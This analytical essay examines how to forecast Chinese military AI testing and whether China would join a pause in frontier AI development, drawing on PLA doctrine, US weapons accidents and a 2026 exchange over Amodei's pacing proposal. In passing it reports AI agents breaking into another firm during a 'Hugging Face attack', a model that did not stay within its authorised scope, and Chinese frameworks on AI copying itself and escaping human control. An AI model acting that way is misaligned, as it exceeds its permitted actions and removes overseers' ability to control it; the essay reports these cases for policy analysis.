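| Doctrine, directives and diplomatic statements | Which tests the rules require, if any | Which decisions officials say people must make | What a government will promise in public | It describes aspirations, sometimes in words that exclude the weapons a military is building |
| Articles by officers and engineers | Which weaknesses specialists see | How they think people and machines should share decisions | Which weaknesses they feel able to discuss | Authors may lack authority, inside information or freedom to speak |
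| Procurement notices | Whether buyers ask for test equipment or set pass marks | Who will use a system, and for what | How much a military reveals to attract bidders | A request doesn't prove that a working system exists |
| Exercises and displays | That a system ran at least once | Very little, since remote control and autonomy look alike | What a military wants others to see | Organisers choose the conditions, and may be making propaganda |

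China's position on autonomous weapons shows that an official statement can commit a government to very little. In April 2018 its delegation told a United Nations group of experts that China wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. But China counted a weapon as fully autonomous only if it worked without any human involvement, could not be stopped, struck indiscriminately, and taught itself new abilities beyond human expectations. As Kania points out, no military seemed to want a weapon that nobody could switch off. China could therefore support the ban without giving up anything it was already developing.

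Procurement notices are more reliable in one respect, because a buyer that misdescribes what it wants will probably get the wrong thing. Sellers have more reason to mislead. *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026) reports that the PLA banned a 266-person IT company from military contracts for a year because it submitted falsified bidding materials, and calls such violations common. So a demanding specification shows what the PLA asked for, which may differ from what it received.

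### Whether a centralised army will automate

Analysts often describe the PLA as centralised and distrustful of its junior officers. They draw opposite conclusions from this about AI.

Some expect the PLA to use AI to make up for officers it doesn't trust. In *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, study the PLA's interest in decision-support systems. This is software that gathers information and suggests targets or plans. They write that the PLA hopes such systems will compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. The Decoder, summarising a related article by the same three researchers, adds that China's leaders distrust their own chain of command and fear that a fast-moving conflict would overwhelm them. CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI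 Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* argues that "intelligentization", the PLA's term for building AI into warfare, aims at highly centralised decision-making, which an enemy might find easier to disrupt. The argument runs:

1. Leaders doubt that junior officers will decide well.
2. Software can bring information from the whole battlefield to senior commanders and work out options for them.
3. The PLA will therefore automate much of the judgement that it now has to leave to those officers.

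Other analysts expect the distrust to extend to machines. Kania writes that Chinese leaders have historically prized central control of the military and may be reluctant to hand it to individual people, "let alone machines", because they fear losing the Party's "absolute command". CEPA's *China Bets Big on Military AI* suggests that centralised decision-making may inhibit the PLA's use of decision-support systems, which the CSET researchers think the PLA wants because of distrust. Larry Wortzel, a specialist on the Chinese military, told The Washington Times (2025) that the PLA's dual command structure may hinder rapid decisions with AI because it makes political commissars equal to commanders.

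Both arguments leave out a premise about whether leaders distrust the software more or less than the officer it would replace. They also use "automation" for two different things. A program at headquarters that ranks targets gives a senior commander more control, while a drone that picks its own target after losing radio contact gives him less. If the PLA bought the program and refused the drone, analysts on both sides could claim to have been right.

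The shared premise also has causes other than culture. Doubts about the officers come from their never having fought a war, and the army has commissars because the Party controls it, which is a matter of regime type. A democracy with an inexperienced officer corps might want the same decision-support software.

Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They found many for decision support, including one for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances above 200 miles. This interest fits the idea of an army that wants more central control, but it doesn't set China apart, since the United States has similar software in its Maven Smart System and Ukraine has its Delta system. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't tell from the requests whether the PLA adopted the systems or how well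 they performed in tests.

In 2020, Kania found no clear evidence that the PLA was more inclined than other militaries to remove people from decisions. She expected it to keep them "in the loop", approving actions, or at least "on the loop", supervising and able to intervene, because the technology wasn't yet good enough to do otherwise. That technical reason has since weakened. The safest forecast is still that the PLA will automate advice to senior commanders before it lets weapons choose targets unsupervised. That outcome would be consistent with either cultural argument, so it would do little to show which is correct.

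### What Chinese specialists worry about

An analyst can partly check what the PLA thinks of military AI by reading its specialists. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), also from CSET, reviewed 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed barriers to developing or fielding it. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of the 59, researchers and engineers in the defence industry 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. Most of the other 11 gave no affiliation.

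Many of the writers distrusted the technology. They wrote that AI could handle narrow tasks but could not reliably tell combatants from civilians, that nobody could fully explain its recommendations, and that an enemy could fool it with manipulated inputs. Several feared that an unreliable system might start or escalate a war.

Data was another worry. Writers at the Dalian Naval Academy explained that the Chinese military keeps some records on paper and seldom digitises them. China has little combat data because it has not fought a war in over four decades. Exercises lack the scale and intensity of real fighting, so a system that learns from them may behave differently in battle.

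The specialists complained that testing is expensive and lacks standards. They noted that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face, and that the tests can be dangerous. Some wanted standard datasets for evaluating AI-enabled missiles, and others wanted dedicated test sites for uncrewed equipment.

These articles are evidence against the view that the PLA has blind faith in technology. They don't show that the PLA tests well, and the complaints about standards suggest that it may not. They also can't show how common the worries are, because Bresnick selected the 59 articles for their discussion of barriers. His search terms included "deterrence" and "strategic stability", which probably favoured authors who already thought about escalation.

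Some authors also had something to gain. The vice chairman of a sensor industry alliance said Chinese sensors were much worse than the best foreign ones, then called for the state to fund companies that develop sensor technology. Bresnick makes no claim about the authors' influence, and cautions that many lack access to secret work and that self-censorship may have shaped what they wrote.

He also found that their concerns about trustworthy AI and secure networks resemble those of the US military. The problems more specific to China, such as the shortage of combat data, can be explained without a distinctive national attitude to risk.

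### The same questions about the United States and Russia

The United States has published more rules than China. Kania describes Pentagon directive 3000.09, which regulates autonomous functions in weapons and defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. She knew of no Chinese equivalent. The State Department later issued a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which CNAS's *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* (2023) called a good step.

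Outsiders can't easily check whether the military follows these rules, because the Pentagon keeps most of its test results secret. Two former directors of the Pentagon's operational testing office warned in War on the Rocks about the risks of fielding software-based systems without rigorous testing. Schmidt, Guertin and Robert argue in *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* that the armed forces now deliver new capabilities too fast for a purchasing system designed around hardware. If Chinese engineers' complaints are a sign that the PLA is careless, then these American complaints are a sign that the US military is careless too.

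Chinese analysts also have to infer American practice from published strategy. In *The shaping of strategic stability by artificial intelligence*, Cai reads a series of US documents as emphasising technological innovation to preserve military advantage, and describes American deterrence policy as an attempt to secure a dominant global role. A reader in Beijing might infer that the Pentagon will skip tests to stay ahead, which would be the same leap American analysts make when they infer Chinese negligence from Chinese ambition.

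For Russia, Cai cites President Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and a report that the Russian military was adding AI to vehicles on land, in the air and under water. Both show ambition, but neither is evidence about testing. Soviet nuclear doctrine is a weak guide too, because Snyder was describing a community of nuclear strategists half a century ago. With so little evidence, analysts should forecast roughly the same testing practice for Russia as for any large military.

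### Accidents and how armed forces buy software

In *Machine Failing* (2024), Jeffrey Ding traces military software accidents to the way armed forces buy software. Researchers had mostly explained such accidents with two older theories. One holds that accidents are unavoidable in systems whose many parts interact quickly and unpredictably, and the other that a well-trained organisation with a strong commitment to safety can prevent them. Ding thinks both theories miss causes that arise before the military receives the system.

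The US military has typically bought software by the *waterfall* method. Officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and operators try it near the end, when changing the basic design would cost too much. Ding argues that this causes accidents because operators get confusing displays, developers miss hazards that an experienced user would notice, and known faults stay unrepaired.

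In July 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. The display did not show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, so operators had to compare successive readings in their heads or on paper during combat. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in Vietnam, had argued fiercely for displaying that rate. He recalled that the Navy and the developers met only once to discuss the written requirements, for a few hours. Tests of Aegis were also unrealistic, because crews could work out roughly when a mock attack would come and from which direction.

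The 153-page official investigation mentions the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA. Ding writes that military operators usually staff such inquiries and avoid implicating senior procurement officials. Soviet scientists likewise blamed Chernobyl mostly on the operators. Under either political system, a military can disclose an accident at length and still leave out one of its main causes.

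The Patriot air defence system shows that a military can find a fault and still not fix it. In the 2003 Iraq War, three of the system's 12 engagements were friendly-fire incidents, which killed three British and American airmen. Training had already revealed its trouble telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones, and a Pentagon task force was later puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem. Ding traces the failure to a development process, going back at least to a 1985 contract, that took operators' feedback only when the system was nearly complete. A forecast that a military will test its software should therefore also cover whether it will act on the results.

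Ding's four cases are all American, because he had better access to interviewees and archives there, so they can't show whether purchasing methods explain differences between countries. Three of the four are accidents, so they can't show how often waterfall projects turn out to be safe. The fourth is the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, in which the US Air Force used software from Kessel Run, a programme that had developed it in repeated cycles instead of one long sequence. *Machine Failing* presents this as evidence that the method can reduce risk. As with China's airlines and chemical plants, a shared national culture can't explain why this case differed from the three accidents. Differences between the services might explain it, and so might the task, since an airlift differs from air defence.

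Purchasing explains the accidents themselves better than culture does, because Ding identifies particular decisions and the people who made them. A cultural account of the *Vincennes* would have to explain why an American engineer saw the danger and his American managers did not.

Ding's theory also changes how to read the Chinese evidence. Many PLA requests have small budgets and allow only three to six months for delivery. Someone who expects Chinese recklessness will conclude that this leaves no time for testing, whereas Probasco and colleagues see prototyping and rapid iteration. Under Ding's theory, such iteration would favour safety if soldiers' complaints reach the programmers. There is some reason to doubt that they do, since CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* counts 2,857 AI-related contract awards over the same two years, to 1,560 organisations, of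 which only 338 won more than one. A supplier without a second contract may never get to fix the problems users found. The requests also included no major weapons systems, which the PLA may buy more slowly and rigidly.

### Observations that would separate the forecasts

More purchases of decision-support software won't settle whether the PLA will automate around its officers or refuse to delegate to machines. These observations would help more:

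- *What a drone does when it loses contact.* If the PLA asks for aircraft that carry on and choose targets alone, it is willing to delegate to machines. If it asks for aircraft that return or wait, it is not. Underwater vehicles are a poor test because communication is so difficult there that any navy would want some autonomy.
- *Who may overrule the software.* Training materials that let junior officers reject a recommendation would count against the claim that the PLA is automating around them. A rule that only headquarters may do so would support it.
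- *Whether commissars keep their say.* If commanders can act on a recommendation without a commissar's agreement, the dual command structure is less of an obstacle than Wortzel expects.
- *When operators first use a system.* Early trials, followed by paid revisions, would predict fewer accidents on Ding's theory, whatever the national culture.
- *What happens after a failed test.* A redesign or a cancelled contract would show that testing affects decisions.

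Predicting disclosure requires separate indicators. The clearest would be a published PLA testing policy or a Chinese counterpart to the Pentagon directive. Unofficial talks might provide earlier hints, although participants who describe their country's practice can't commit its military to anything. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have convened a dialogue between American and Chinese experts since October 2019, and members of both delegations contributed to *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Sisson).

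An analyst could test the centralised-command premise by sampling Chinese and American requests for drone software and recording what each requires the drone to do if it loses its connection. The analyst should save copies of the requests, because those that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online. If the two militaries ask for the same behaviour about equally often, knowing that the PLA is centralised has not improved the forecast.

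## Predicting whether a rival would pause

A government or company considering a pause wants to know whether its rival will pause too. A simple model shows when the answer should change the decision. Let *a* be the value to us if both sides pause, *b* if we pause and the rival continues, *c* if we continue and the rival pauses, and *d* if neither pauses. Let *p* be the chance that the rival pauses, and suppose for now that nothing we do affects it. On average, pausing is then worth *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, and continuing is worth *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

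Suppose also that we would rather share a pause than run ahead alone (*a* > *c*), and would rather race than be the only side to stop (*d* > *b*). Pausing is better when

*p* > (*d* − *b*) / ((*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*))

If *a* = 10, *b* = 0, *c* = 8 and *d* = 3, the threshold is 3 / (2 + 3), or 60 per cent. The four values are illustrative, since nobody has measured what the outcomes are worth. With these values, an adviser should recommend pausing if they put the rival's chance of pausing at 70 per cent, and continuing if they put it at 50 per cent.

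But a rival usually watches what we do. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that they pause if we do, and only a 10 per cent chance if we don't. Pausing is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and continuing is worth 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.5. Pausing is therefore better, even though 50 per cent is below the earlier threshold. If the rival had a 50 per cent chance of pausing whatever we did, continuing would be better, because it would be worth 5.5.

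The analyst therefore needs two forecasts of what a rival would do, one if America keeps racing and one if America stops. A claim such as "China won't slow down" doesn't distinguish between these cases. It may be a fair summary of what China does while America races, but little evidence of what China would do if America stopped.

In the model, if we would rather lead than share a pause (*c* > *a*), no forecast about an unresponsive rival can make pausing worthwhile. Many Chinese commentators think American companies have this preference.

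### What the model leaves out

Real pauses are usually partial. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in November 2026 Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months. If Chinese developers kept going at full speed and the whole delay came out of that gap, six weeks would use up between 12 and 23 per cent of it. The company would lose something by slowing alone, but far less than the model's drop from 3 to 0 suggests.

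Some safety measures cost little. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test models for dangerous capabilities, at $5 million and $15 million. Those sums are tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model. A country can afford tests on that scale whatever its rival does, so it doesn't need to predict what the rival will do before requiring them.

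The model also does not account for who is ahead. If the rival trails by a wide margin, we may pause alone and still lead at the end, which raises *b*. Raising *b* from 0 to 2 lowers the threshold from 60 to 33 per cent. If *b* rises above *d*, pausing is better even if the rival is certain to continue, so a prediction based on its culture would not change the decision.

Each side in the model is a single actor that can see what the other does. In practice, several companies in each country decide separately, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a company has stopped a training run. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai noted that, in an earlier report, Anthropic made a pause conditional on effective verification and on leading laboratories in several countries stopping together. Anthropic thought a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind and achieve much less.

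### The exchange of September to December 2026

The argument became public on Saturday 12 September, when Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry had to improve its models more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The other was that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a more capable swarm of misaligned agents might do. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

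Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, common limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. He said pacing did not mean halting training.

The essay also discussed policy towards China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei backed restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and measures against unauthorised distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes his aim to keep democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible", so that democracies would have room to slow down.

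On 13 September, within a day of the essay's publication, the Global Times, a Communist Party tabloid, called it a Cold War playbook. Forbes' *Kina odbacuje pozive na usporavanje razvoja AI-ja* reports that the newspaper said Amodei wanted to choke China's development first and offer conditional talks about slowing down once the gap had widened. The next day the state-owned China Daily accused Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk of a "coordinated play", according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*. The same editorial said China and the United States should cooperate on dangers neither could manage alone.

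The foreign ministry was less direct. On 14 September its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", but Forbes notes that he did not comment on the pacing proposals. He sounded more conciliatory a day later. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) quotes him calling for governments to strengthen safeguards promptly so that AI does not get out of control. He wanted the United Nations to play the main role.

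Also on 14 September, China issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework at a cybersecurity conference in Jinan. The framework states that AI is showing a tendency towards recursive self-improvement and calls for vigilance about whether the technology's speed and direction might exceed human control. Two days earlier, Amodei had given recursive self-improvement as his first reason for slowing down.

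The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* compares the earlier versions, which had already raised this concern. In 2024 the drafters declined to rule out that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. In 2025 they added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control", which an expert commentary on the regulator's website linked to threats to human survival. An analyst who read only the mid-September editorials would have missed how far Chinese officials and Amodei agreed about the danger.

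President Xi Jinping met President Trump in Washington on 24 and 25 September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' accounts. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House called these "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term, super intelligence, while China's State Council called them "AI incidents". Neither government agreed to slow anything down. Xi said at the White House that AI must remain under human control. Trump said he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

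Amodei and OpenAI published further essays on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He welcomed the incident channel but kept export controls in the plan.

Days later, Chinese specialists replied at a forum in Hong Kong. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI, said that "development is paramount" and that regulators shouldn't curb progress over any single worry. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests. But he also urged mandatory incident reporting, and cited civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation.

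Gong asked both governments to make the incident channel work by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. Free Press Journal, relaying the South China Morning Post, reports that the channel's status is unclear. The American treasury secretary and the Chinese vice-premier apparently held no follow-up meeting on it at the November Apec summit in Shenzhen. The channel's existence is therefore weak evidence that either side would use it to disclose an incident.

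### Whether American calls protect an American lead

In a long article on the slowdown calls, the Global Times set out its case with the help of Chinese analysts. Put as premises, with the same labels as the American arguments about China, it runs:

1. The companies asking for a slowdown are ahead and would profit from staying there. *(Incentive)*
2. Audits and compliance rules burden latecomers more than established companies. *(Incentive)*
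3. Amodei combines the slowdown with chip controls and measures against distillation aimed at China. *(Track record)*
4. Anthropic and OpenAI have kept buying computing power and releasing models. *(Track record)*
5. Americans use safety as a cover for technological hegemony. *(Culture)*

The conclusion is that the calls are meant to make a temporary lead permanent, and that China would lose by accepting them.

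Readers can conclude without studying American culture that Amodei's pacing proposal, as written, would preserve an American advantage. He writes that pacing could work without sacrificing the United States' lead. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had argued in a paper that tighter controls might "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by 2028.

The Global Times's case that safety is a pretext rests partly on timing, since Amodei's essay appeared the day after reports that Anthropic would try to raise $100 billion by selling shares. One analyst it interviewed said the slowdown could be a way to present weaker growth as responsible leadership. That is possible, but a warning that products will arrive more slowly could just as easily put investors off.

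Some Americans draw the same conclusion from the same facts. The Global Times quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI official, who called the proposal regulatory capture. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Critics in Washington became suspicious by looking at the company's incentives, so a distinctively Chinese outlook isn't needed to explain Chinese suspicion.

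A better test is what the companies gave up. If the calls were only meant to hold back competitors, Anthropic and OpenAI would likely have asked for rules that bind everyone and avoided slowing down alone, because whichever company slowed down would lose ground to the other. Their conduct doesn't fit that prediction well.

- After the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI stopped training one of the models involved while it strengthened its isolated test environment, according to Inc. Russia. In August it paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks, as Axios reported at the time.
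- In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost" in its own words, which Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports.
- Reuters reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the scope it was authorised to act in.
- Anthropic's six-week delay followed in November, with more than 100 additional employees moving to safety work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it.

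The OpenAI cases are weaker evidence of principle than they look. A company whose agents have just broken into another firm has legal and reputational reasons to stop. Shelving the release also didn't delay OpenAI for long, since it had released Astra 6.2 by late November, according to Zvi's *AI #196*. Anthropic's delay is better evidence because no accident forced it, though Anthropic is the source of that claim and judges its own standards.

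Anthropic's written policy supports a more sceptical reading. Semafor reported that in February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Amodei reasons similarly in his essay that a lead makes it possible to slow down. This doesn't prove bad faith, but by Anthropic's own rule a company in Moonshot's or DeepSeek's position would have no obligation to pause either.

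The fifth premise, that the calls for a slowdown were part of a plan for American hegemony, fits the evidence worst. If it were true, the American government should have supported the calls. Instead, Mint reports that Trump told Nvidia's chief executive that the United States must beat China and dismissed the fears about AI as a "hoax". A Chinese analyst could reply that Trump's refusal also expresses hegemonism, since he wants to win, but then hegemonism explains the call for a slowdown and its rejection equally well, so it would have been useless for predicting either.

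A narrower claim still holds, which is that the American companies want both to slow down and to stay ahead, and have made some sacrifices to slow down. An analyst can test this by watching what the companies do if a Chinese model catches up. Anthropic's policy implies that the company would then be less willing to pause.

### Four explanations of China's refusal

China's refusal was fairly specific. State media rejected a slowdown on American terms. Gao rejected a general brake but accepted limits on systems that rewrite their own goals. These limits overlap with Amodei's proposed limit on recursive self-improvement. According to Mint, Chinese executives have generally not advocated slowing down as a safety measure, unlike some of their American counterparts.

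The cultural explanation is that Chinese leaders put growth and national strength above caution, and would refuse a pause on any terms. Its supporters would quote remarks like "Development is paramount." But Trump's position was close to Beijing's. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* described a fearful industry facing fearless governments in both countries. If two leaderships with different histories and institutions give similar answers, a trait peculiar to one of them isn't a good explanation.

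In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, says that Chinese researchers prefer safer problems and that too few will bet on an unproven approach. He attributes this to both culture and business conditions. He was talking about risk to a research project, not danger to the public, so his remarks don't show that Chinese developers are careful about hazards, but they do show how easily someone could build a cultural argument for the opposite prediction.

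*Distrust.* Chinese leaders may expect the United States to exploit a joint pause or cheat on it. The Global Times made this kind of argument when it objected to widening the gap before negotiating. Distrust explains why China would reject Amodei's terms yet agree to an incident channel and support a United Nations process, where Washington wouldn't write the rules alone. It can also make a sincere pause look like a trick. A worrying precedent is the Soviet Union, which secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after the United States had renounced its own.

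Chan thinks Chinese leaders and founders don't share the American fear of runaway AI. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* similarly reports that policymakers in Beijing mostly see AI as powerful but governable, and have not proposed embedding independent monitors in companies.

By late 2026 a strong version of this explanation had become hard to defend. Besides the framework and Xi's statements, Premier Li Qiang had warned in June of "losing control of technology" (The Standard, *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*). Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), three American researchers who visited Shanghai and Beijing in April to discuss loss of control, report in *Ahead of Beijing* that they found a basis for structured dialogue. They had gone there to promote such a dialogue, so their optimism deserves somewhat less weight. Brian Tse,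 the founder of Concordia AI, told CNA that experts in the two countries largely agree on the risks and differ in how they frame and rank them.

A person's belief about AI risk may be a poor guide to whether they would support a slowdown. Gao still opposed one five years after he co-authored the paper on uncontrolled self-improvement, when that process was apparently under way. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua University, said at the same forum that recursive self-improvement was more than a theoretical possibility. These specialists accept the danger but prefer a remedy other than slowing down.

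If every company slows down together, a trailing company gives up its chance to catch up, while the leader keeps its customers. This should apply to any trailing company, so it can be checked against companies outside China that are also behind.

Meta is a useful case because it trails Anthropic and OpenAI but is American and can buy the best chips. ETV Bharat reported in September that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. He also said that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. Z.ai similarly delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights, while Chinese executives stayed out of the campaign for a general slowdown. A company in either country can delay its own product because of a particular danger and still oppose a rule that would keep companies in their current ranking.

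Musk is a counterexample to the idea that trailing developers oppose slowing down. His AI company also trails the leaders, yet he replied to Amodei's essay with "Dario is right". A social media post commits him to very little, so delaying one of his own models would be stronger evidence. Trump's refusal to slow down doesn't fit this explanation either, because he leads the country that is ahead. Being behind may explain what companies want, but the governments of both the leading and the trailing country declined to slow down.

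The four explanations make different predictions about future events. The table shows what each, taken alone, implies about China's willingness to join a slowdown.

| Explanation | Washington removes chip controls from its offer | A Chinese developer takes the lead | A Chinese model causes a serious accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | No change | No change | Little change |
| Distrust | Rises | Little change towards American proposals | Little change towards American proposals |
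| Different beliefs about risk | No change | No change | Rises |
| Trailing position | Little change, since a pause would still freeze the gap | Rises | Little change |

Distrust and China's position behind the United States explain more of the record so far than culture does. They explain why China accepted the channel and the dialogue, which did not set it back, and rejected a slowdown that would have preserved an American lead. But a government can have several reasons for refusing, so China might still refuse if one of them were removed.

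### How much Chinese progress depends on American work

Even if China never agreed to pause, its developers might slow down when American developers did, because they learn so much from American work. In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, tried to estimate this effect. It put Chinese developers six to seven months behind the American frontier, and said they would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they couldn't follow American work.

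The estimate combines several pieces of other people's research:

1. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compares the release dates of models with similar abilities and finds that Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average.
2. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. Judging from how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months.
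3. IFP estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months, partly on the basis of experiments that DeepSeek ran with its R1 model.
4. Subtracting 6.5 from 13 leaves a gap close to the one that Epoch AI observed.

In ChinaTalk's view, the benefit of following is somewhat larger than 6.5 months because distillation is only one part of it. A company that waits can also buy the same training environments and datasets for much less, copy techniques that others have proved, or benefit from theft. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who ride in another's slipstream. Yao described something similar from the Chinese side, saying that once someone has shown that an approach is feasible, Chinese teams are confident they can work it out within months.

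The estimate implies that the American lead might hardly change if American companies held finished models back for an extra six months of testing, because Chinese developers would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from. Limits on American computing power would reduce the lead more, though ChinaTalk doubts that they would eliminate it, because each further step in capability takes a multiple of the computing power needed for the last.

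As a rough calculation, if a 16-fold advantage in computing power is worth 13 months and every doubling counts equally, each doubling is worth 3.25 months. Suppose American companies gave up half their computing power. Their lead from computing power would eventually fall to 9.75 months. If a rival always recovers 6.5 months by following, the remaining gap is 3.25 months. If it recovers half of whatever lead there is, the gap is nearly five months. With three-quarters of the computing power gone, the first assumption leaves no gap and the second leaves 3.25 months. Whether American companies would keep a lead after a deep cut therefore depends on whether following recovers a fixed number of months or a share of the lead, which nobody has measured.

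ChinaTalk concedes that evidence on distillation is scarce and that other estimates vary widely. It also estimates that release dates understate the American lead by about two months, because American companies wait longer to release strong models, but its headline figures don't seem to include those two months. The 6.5 months left over could be close to the seven observed only because errors cancel out.

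Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, gives a new model a very efficient start, but thinks it is far from the main source of Chinese progress. If he is right, an American slowdown would hold Chinese developers back less than if they relied mainly on distillation, and a unilateral pause would give up more of the American lead. ChinaTalk doubts the alternative explanation that Chinese companies use their computing power more efficiently, because companies with more computing power can run more experiments and so should find more improvements.

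American defences against distillation may soon provide evidence on Beren's view. Anthropic says early results suggest that its measures have cut the data harvested from its models by 90 to 99 per cent. But resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and a model's code and actions stay visible even when its reasoning is hidden. If the measures hold and Chinese developers don't fall further behind over the following year, Beren's view will look stronger.

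In the payoff model, ChinaTalk's argument is mainly about *b*, the value of pausing alone, rather than the chance that China pauses. If Chinese progress slowed after an American pause, an observer could easily think China was reciprocating when its developers were only short of models to learn from. The mistake would matter if that shortage ended, for instance because more chips became available, since nothing would then hold those developers back.

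### A Chinese model as capable as Mythos

The next useful case may be a Chinese model that can hack as well as Anthropic's Mythos. Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai, said in June that China would have one before the end of 2026. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* asks whether Xi would then license such models, lock them down or let companies release them. It reports that Mythos had led the White House to require, in effect, prior approval for frontier models, despite Trump's hostility to a slowdown.

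The timing of a pause matters more for Chinese developers because many publish their weights. An American company can withdraw a closed model after finding a fault, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so a pause over misuse has to come before their release to have much effect.

Delaying a release is a separate forecasting question from halting training over recursive self-improvement. Z.ai has already delayed releasing one set of weights, and Chinese officials openly fear cyberattacks, so another release delay is quite likely whatever American companies do. To halt training, a company would have to let competitors gain on it because of a danger it may hope to control by other means, and the Hong Kong forum suggests that influential Chinese scientists would advise against it. Another release delay should raise the estimated chance that Chinese developers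 pause over particular dangers. It wouldn't show that an American pause makes them more likely to do so, unless they also delay more often when American companies are holding back.

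## Stereotyping, mirror-imaging and other errors, and how to detect them

Analysts who have already decided what Chinese developers are like can explain new evidence without learning from it. When Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights over hacking risk, for example, an analyst who thought Chinese developers reckless could call the delay an exception, and one who thought them cautious could call it typical.

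Many psychologists use "stereotype" neutrally, for any belief about what a group is like. *Accuracy of consensual stereotypes in moral foundations* uses the word this way and reports that shared beliefs about groups are often accurate, except those about national character. A forecaster needs a narrower definition, in which a stereotype is a generalisation that someone applies to members of a group without checking whether it fits them. It differs from a supported generalisation in the evidence behind it, whether it allows for variation within the group, and whether the person making it would give it up if the evidence changed.

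Dan Wang's claim that the United States is a "lawyerly society" and China an "engineering state", which he repeats in The Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, does fairly well on two of the three criteria, evidence and revision. His evidence includes the nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity that China has added since 2020, against roughly 200 in the United States. He also revises his forecasts, and writes that he used to think the engineering state was better placed to win in the long run. He allows less for variation, and describes both countries as "playing to type". His generalisation supports a forecast about power stations much better than one about whether Moonshot tests its models for biological risks.

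### What people believe about national character

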